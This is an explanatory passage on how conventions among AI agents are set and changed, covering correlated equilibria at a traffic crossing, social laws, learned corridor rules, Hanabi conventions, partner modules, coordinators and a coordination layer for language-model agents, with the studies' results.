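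An experiment could test how an established convention changes by training many populations separately in a game with two equally good conventions, A and B, and selecting those that settled on A. The researchers would replace between 0% and 60% of each population with agents that always follow B and let the rest continue learning. They would repeat this with frozen networks, with different learning speeds, and with B worth more than A. They would then pair the retrained agents with independent populations that had always followed B, and with saved copies of the original A agents. If the retrained agents scored well with both, they would have added a convention. If they scored well only with the B populations, they would have replaced A with B. If they scored well only with one another, they would have formed a third convention that neither group shared.

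## Putting coordination in a separate layer

Retraining a group of networks to follow a new convention is slow, and the group may return to the old one during retraining. Developers can make a convention easier to change by keeping it out of the networks' main weights. They can write it down as a rule, confine it to a replaceable part of the network, or hand it to a coordination layer, a component outside the individual policies that sets roles, signals, message routes or priorities among agents.

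| Design | Where the convention is | How developers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | Spread through each network's weights | Retrain the agents |
| Written rules taught during training | In the rules, then in the weights | Edit the rules and retrain |
| Separate partner modules | In a part of the network for each partner | Train a new module |
| Outside coordinator | In signals that agents receive as they act | Send different signals |
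| Full central control | In one program that chooses every agent's actions | Change that program |

An agent in the first row can still be flexible. The final agent that Sriraman and colleagues trained can follow several conventions, but its weights encode all of them, so adding another would take more training.

### A crossing with and without a traffic light

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or yield. Each cell gives the row driver's payoff, then the column driver's.

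| | Go | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver goes and the other yields. Drivers who have no way to tell which of them should go are left with a third, in which both choose at random. If the other driver goes with probability q, then on average

going pays 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q

yielding pays q

These are equal when q = 2/13, and each driver then earns 2/13, or about 0.15. Both drivers yield in 72% of encounters and collide in 2.4%.

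A traffic light could show green to one driver and red to the other, with each equally likely to get the green. If both obey it, each averages 1.5, about ten times as much. Neither gains by disobeying. A driver who sees red knows that the other is going, and would get −10 by going instead of 1 by waiting. A driver who sees green would get 0 by waiting instead of 2 by going, because the other is waiting.

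This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. An outside device draws a combination of actions at random and shows each player only its own action. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its assigned action while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. This one is not, because drivers who choose independently cannot split the two good outcomes evenly without sometimes crashing or both waiting.

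A priority rule, such as "the driver on the right goes first", can also coordinate the drivers without a device. If each driver is on the right half the time, both again average 1.5. But the rule works only if both drivers know it. If one follows it while the other still goes with probability 2/13, the first averages 0.15, no more than by choosing at random, and the second averages −0.19. If one driver gives priority to the right and the other to the left, both go in half of their encounters and both yield in the other half, for an average of −5.

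A traffic light has the same weakness, since a driver who takes red to mean "go" would also average −5 with an ordinary driver. So drivers still need a shared convention about what an outside signal means. But one such convention can serve every crossing, including those where no priority rule gives a clear answer.

### Rules that designers choose in advance

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied rules that designers fix before the agents start running, so that programs by different programmers can work side by side. A social law restricts what agents may do in certain situations and otherwise leaves them free to pursue their own goals. The priority rule at the crossing, for example, removes one option from one driver. Shoham and Tennenholtz first applied the idea to mobile robots. The coordination principles that developers can put in language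 model agents' prompts are a looser version of it.

In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) describe social laws as allowing designs between full central control and full decentralisation. Designers set the constraints centrally, but the agents then work individually. Several laws may be good enough, so designers need a way to choose. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) suggest the law that constrains agents least while still letting them achieve their goals. This gives an agent the most freedom to change its behaviour when its abilities or goals change, without getting in the others' way. A law that made the driver on the left stop even at an empty crossing would fail this test, because it would delay that driver when nobody else was waiting to cross.

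The theory assumes that agents obey the law. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that this may not hold when agents have different designers, some of whom may consider a law irrational. For example, a law that made both drivers yield would give each a reason to break it, since a driver who went while the other yielded would earn 2 points instead of 0. No driver gains by breaking the priority rule, but even a rule like that can be unwelcome. If one company's cars had priority at every crossing, no car would gain by disobeying, but that company would earn 2 points each time and its competitors 1.

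### Teaching corridor rules to robots

If agents learn their behaviour, designers also have to get the rules into the networks. Damani, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *PRIMAL2*, did this for simulated robots that travel through a grid with corridors one robot wide. Each robot controls its own movements and sees an area of 11 by 11 squares. When it reaches a goal, it immediately receives another. The robots had to learn two rules:

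- Do not enter a corridor if a robot inside is coming the other way.
- Do not turn back inside a corridor unless it is blocked.

Without such training, the robots took the shortest route to their own goals, even when coordinating would have helped them all. Damani and colleagues report that the robots could not learn the rules effectively from rewards. The researchers instead labelled each of a robot's five possible moves as valid or invalid at every step, and added a supervised loss that penalises the network for giving an invalid move a high probability. The penalty applies directly to each choice, so training doesn't rely on tracing later rewards back to the move that caused the trouble. A marker at the entrance to a corridor also showed robots when another robot was about to come out, which they needed to know to follow the first rule. By the end of training, more than 99.5% of the moves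 the robots chose were valid.

Learning the rules made almost no difference in teams of up to 64 robots, but it raised the number of goals reached per step by around 10% in teams of 128 or more. Damani and colleagues suggest that in small teams, the loss of freedom to move cancels out the benefit of order.

They also compared the robots with central planners. The table shows the average number of goals reached per step on two standard maps. The central planner shown is Windowed-PBS, which had up to 60 seconds each time it planned new routes.

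| Map | Robots | PRIMAL2 | Central planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 4–64 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Warehouse | 128–512 | 1.49 | 1.95 |
| Warehouse | 1,024–2,048 | 3.36 | Ran out of time |
| Maze | 4–64 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Maze | 128–512 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Maze | 1,024–2,048 | 1.05 | Ran out of time |

Central planning gave better results when it could finish in time. In moderate and large teams, it took more than ten times as long as PRIMAL2 to plan new routes. But the trained robots are harder to revise, because a new corridor rule would need new labels and another training run. Training took about ten hours on one workstation.

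### Conventions as extra actions

*Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi* (Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman, 2024) gives agents written conventions as additional actions. Each convention is a sequence of steps, and each step has a condition that determines when it is available and a rule that turns it into an ordinary move. For example, the first step of a two-step convention might be available when the partner holds a playable card, and turn into a hint about that card. After receiving the hint, the partner can choose the second step, which turns into playing the card.

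The agents still learn when to use each convention. A partner has to opt in by choosing the convention's next step, and can make an ordinary move instead if that is better. The method adds no communication channel, so partners can recognise a convention only from the moves they see.

Bredell and colleagues took the conventions from the H-Group's list and added them to Rainbow, a standard learning method. The table gives average scores out of 25.

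| Players | Self-play without conventions | Self-play with conventions | Cross-play with conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.64 | 20.65 | 17.02 |
| 3 | 18.71 | 20.32 | 18.60 |
| 4 | 18.00 | 20.09 | 18.56 |
| 5 | 15.26 | 19.05 | 17.69 |

In two-player games, ordinary Rainbow agents scored only 2.91 in cross-play, so the conventions greatly improved compatibility while leaving self-play unchanged. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Bredell and colleagues trained ten agents for each number of players and reported cross-play for the best combination, which probably overstates how well a typical pair would do.

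The agents were compatible because they had all learned from the same list of conventions. They chose convention steps over ordinary moves about 70% of the time. They also had trouble learning some conventions, which Bredell and colleagues attribute to the network's lack of memory, since some conventions help only many turns later. Agents may therefore fail to learn when to use a convention even though it is on the list.

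### Separate modules for tasks and partners

Designers can also leave conventions for the network to learn but separate them from its other knowledge. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built a policy from one task module, which it uses with everyone, and a partner module for each partner. The probability of an action is proportional to

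the task module's probability × the partner module's probability

Suppose two players score by pulling the same lever, and only levers 2 and 4 out of eight are worth any points. The task module should give each of those levers a probability of 1/2. If the module for one partner gives lever 2 nine times the probability of lever 4, the agent will pull lever 2 nine times in ten with that partner.

Training doesn't produce this division automatically, because the task module could learn one partner's habits and leave the other modules to correct for them. Shih and colleagues therefore added a loss that pulls the task module towards the average of the agent's policies across all its training partners. Averaging tends to remove arbitrary habits but keeps any action the task requires.

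When the agent meets a new partner, it starts a fresh partner module, keeps the task module, and continues to train both. Where only one action is good, the task module already favours it. Where several actions are good, the agent explores only those, such as two levers instead of eight. Shih and colleagues tested this in a lever game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi. Agents trained with the extra loss generally adapted best, ahead of agents with a single network for all partners and agents with separate modules but without the extra loss.

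Shih and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the task changed but the partners stayed the same. They froze the partner modules and retrained the task module with half the partners. The agent could then play the new task with the other half without further training, and it did so better than agents trained without the extra loss. The method assumes that partners carry their conventions over to a new task when the good options stay the same. A study of 23 pairs of people supported this assumption: after practising together, pairs did much better on their first try at a new task if its two good options were the ones they had chosen between before.

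The agent must be told who its partner is so that it can use the right module. The design speeds up adaptation to a new partner, but it doesn't provide zero-shot coordination because each new partner requires a new module and further training.

### A coordinator that keeps working after training

In all the learned designs above, agents act only on their own observations. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is not enough for a team whose task keeps changing. Researchers usually use centralised training with decentralised execution for cooperative teams. The training program uses information about the whole team, for example to work out whose action earned a reward, but afterwards each agent has only its own observations. If the best roles then change for a reason that no agent can see, the team cannot realign. More training would not solve this, because it would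 only help agents make better use of the information they have.

Lee and colleagues propose centralised training with mixed execution. A coordinator observes the state of the whole team and, every k steps, sends each agent a signal such as a role or a subgoal. Each agent chooses its actions based on its observations and the latest signal. In one version, the agents first learn a range of behaviours, each linked to a signal. Developers then freeze the agents and train the coordinator to choose signals that raise the team's reward.

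The update period k connects this to the other designs:

- As k becomes infinitely large, the coordinator sends one signal at the start and no more, which amounts to assigning fixed roles.
- Without that first signal, or with one that carries no information, the team is back to ordinary decentralised execution.
- When k = 1, agents receive a new signal at every step but still choose their own actions. This becomes full central control only if each signal is itself an action.

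Full central control quickly becomes impractical because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten robots with five moves each have almost 10 million joint actions.

The evidence that Lee and colleagues offer beyond this argument is a set of proofs and a simulation, both based on a small game. N agents each choose one of N lanes. An agent alone in its lane gains 1 point, and agents that share a lane each lose c. If the agents are identical and cannot tell themselves apart, the only equilibrium in which all use the same strategy is to choose a lane at random. An agent then has its lane to itself with probability

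(1 − 1/N)^(N−1)

which is 42% for four agents and approaches 37% as the team grows. With c = 1, four agents choosing at random have a combined average of about −0.6 points, while a coordinator that assigns them different lanes earns them 4.

This first result doesn't show that a team needs a coordinator during execution. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that fixed roles or identity numbers would also solve the problem, as a priority rule does at the crossing. Their case for a coordinator depends on a second version, in which four agents play for 200 steps, the correct assignment changes every 25 steps, and only the coordinator can see the new assignment.

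Every coordinator that Lee and colleagues tested did better than the decentralised agents. Coordinators that updated at least once every 25 steps caught every change, while slower ones missed some. The time a team needed to recover from a change grew in proportion to k. The researchers also switched the coordinator off, so that agents kept following the last signal they had received. In one setting, this cut the team's total from 670 points to 432. Teams with less frequent updates lost a smaller share of their points.

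The simulation illustrates the argument but hardly tests it, because the game is designed to hide the information the agents need. In real settings, agents can often observe evidence of a change. An agent that keeps colliding in its usual lane has evidence that something has changed, and the coding agents in OvercookedV2 established new signals by seeing which deliveries succeeded. Lee and colleagues accept that decentralised policies may be enough when agents can infer the state of the team from what they observe. The argument is strongest when agents cannot infer it, or cannot do so fast enough.

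Agents could instead share what they know by messaging one another. Lee and colleagues object that learned messages often work only among the agents that learned them, so replacing one agent can break the system. And if every agent can reach every other, the system could already collect the same information in one place.

Industrial robot fleets often already handle coordination in a separate layer. Under the VDA 5050 interface standard, robots report their status to a central controller that assigns orders and routes, while each robot handles its own local movement. Lee and colleagues note that one deployment with a similar division of work recently passed one million robots. These fleets show that the design is practical, but Lee and colleagues don't compare them with decentralised alternatives.

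### Leaving coordination to an optimiser

A coordinator doesn't have to learn how to coordinate. In Deep Coordinator, which Kuperman, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Unfolded Coordination*, developed for fleets of cars and drones, a mathematical optimiser plans the vehicles' paths and a neural network only tunes the optimiser. The optimiser, ADMM-DDP, keeps two versions of each vehicle's path and repeats three steps:

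1. Plan a low-cost path for each vehicle separately, with a penalty for differing from the safe version.
2. Adjust the safe versions so that the vehicles avoid obstacles and one another.
3. Update the penalties according to the differences that remain.

For one coordinate x of a planned path and its safe version y, the penalty is

λ(x − y) + (ρ/2)(x − y)²

The third step updates λ, but engineers usually set ρ by hand. If ρ is too small, the planned paths can remain far from the safe ones, and if it is extremely large, the paths hardly move from where they started. A large fleet may have thousands of such settings, and the best values vary by problem.

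Deep Coordinator runs 30 rounds of the optimiser and uses a small recurrent network to set the penalties before each round. Kuperman and colleagues trained it on 80 problems for each of three tasks and tested it on 20 others. In the tests, 15 cars crossed a field of obstacles, 8 cars went through a four-way junction, and 10 drones swapped places among obstacles. Deep Coordinator found paths of similar cost 6.18 to 9.44 times faster than the hand-tuned optimiser. Running the ordinary optimiser until it converged gave paths of similar cost that broke the safety constraints less, but took 13.8 to 18.6 times as long as Deep Coordinator.

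The trained networks also worked for teams up to eight times larger than those they had trained on. The network sets the penalties for one vehicle at one moment, based on whether that vehicle's two paths agree, which looks much the same however many vehicles there are. The optimiser handles the interactions between vehicles. The junction was harder to scale up because additional cars change who should give way to whom, but Deep Coordinator was still about five times faster.

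Vehicles in such a fleet don't need a right-of-way rule, because the optimiser works out their order each time. But this works only among vehicles that share an optimiser. The planning problems have many locally optimal solutions, and Deep Coordinator finds a good one that isn't guaranteed to be the best. Two fleets with separate optimisers could therefore end up with different orders at the same junction, just as separate training runs produce different conventions.

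### A coordination layer for language model agents

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that developers specify coordination separately from the agents and from the information the agents can use. They cite an earlier analysis of more than 1,600 runs of such systems, which traced 79% of failures to specification and coordination problems. Their layer has seven components:

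1. the agents, described only by the form of their inputs and outputs
2. who can send messages to whom
3. who has authority over each decision
4. when agents act, for example in rounds or whenever a message arrives
5. how the system combines the agents' outputs
6. when the process stops
7. what happens if an agent fails to respond, gives an unusable answer or persistently disagrees

Comparisons between such systems often change both the agents' information and their organisation, so researchers cannot tell which made the difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore tested five arrangements with the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template, varying only the instructions for each role. The agents, which could not search the web, estimated the probability of "yes" in 100 prediction markets that had closed after the model's training data ended.

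The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per market |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence, from research to forecast | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| A planner that divides the work among specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
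| Agents that criticise one another and revise | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Agents that revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |
| The market's own price | 0.152 | |

No arrangement beat the market price. With 100 markets, none of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant, even before correction for the number of comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 markets to confirm that seeking agreement is worse than the alternatives, and up to about 2,500 to tell most of the others apart. The cost differences are clearer, but the arrangements also used different total amounts of computing, so one might do better partly because it uses more.

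Before the experiment, they predicted how each arrangement would affect calibration (whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time) and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. They count three of the five predictions as upheld, including one that was only partly upheld. One case suggests how the layer can matter. In a market on the price of crude oil, where the outcome was "yes", the two arrangements in which agents revised their answers after seeing one another's gave probabilities of 12% and 15%. The other three gave 55% to 85%.

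The experiment shows that researchers can vary the layer while keeping the model fixed. It provides little evidence about incompatible conventions, because all the agents ran on one model and the task didn't require them to make matching choices. A more direct test would be to have agents from different developers play a game such as Cat and Dog and see whether one specification works for all of them.

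### Weighing the advantages and risks

An outside layer can change a convention much faster. A coordinator can switch everyone at once, which avoids the mismatches of a gradual change, as long as every agent receives the update. If one driver at the crossing follows a new priority rule and the other follows the old one, they may both go.

The layer can also be easier to inspect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that an explicit specification lets developers trace each output to a particular agent and the authority it had. The Tartu driving study, by contrast, did not establish what determined which vehicle went first. Much of this advantage disappears if the coordinator is a trained network. People may be able to read a signal such as "wait" without knowing why the network chose it, and they may not be able to read a learned numerical code at all.

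A coordinator that updates every k steps responds to changes late, by an average of (k − 1)/2 steps if the changes come at random times. With a change every 25 steps, agents follow outdated signals about 8% of the time when k = 5 and 48% when k = 25. More frequent updates reduce the delay but require more communication and make the team more dependent on the coordinator.

A fault in the coordinator can affect every agent simultaneously. Suppose the traffic light wrongly shows green to both drivers with probability f. When a driver sees green, the chance that the other driver also sees green is

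2f/(1 + f)

Going is worthwhile only if this is below 2/13, so f must be below 1/12. If the light fails this way more often, drivers do better not to trust a green light.

Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent that misses an update can keep following its last signal or fall back on its own policy. Which is safer depends on the task. A driver who acts on an old green light may cause a collision, whereas two drivers who both fall back on yielding lose only a little time. The two drivers then need a rule they already share to get moving again, so even agents with a coordinator need some conventions of their own. Lee and colleagues generally assume that the coordinator can be trusted, and say their design offers no guarantee against a corrupted one.

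The parties must also accept whoever operates the coordinator. Lee and colleagues limit their proposal to teams with a single operator and a shared reward. In such a team, a coordinator can send one warehouse robot on a longer route to relieve congestion, because the whole team benefits. But if several companies shared a coordinator, a company whose cars always got the longer route would have a reason to withdraw.

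They exclude autonomous driving for a related reason. Each car plans for itself in a shared environment, so they treat driving as zero-shot coordination, in which a single learning agent must coordinate with strangers. This rules out a coordinator that assigns roles to every car, but not all outside signals. A public authority can install traffic lights and signs without access to any car's plans, and cars from competing companies can all use them.

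Developers still have to train their cars to follow those signals. The reward for the Tartu vehicles included no penalty for crossing a stop line, and the vehicles almost completely ignored the lines.
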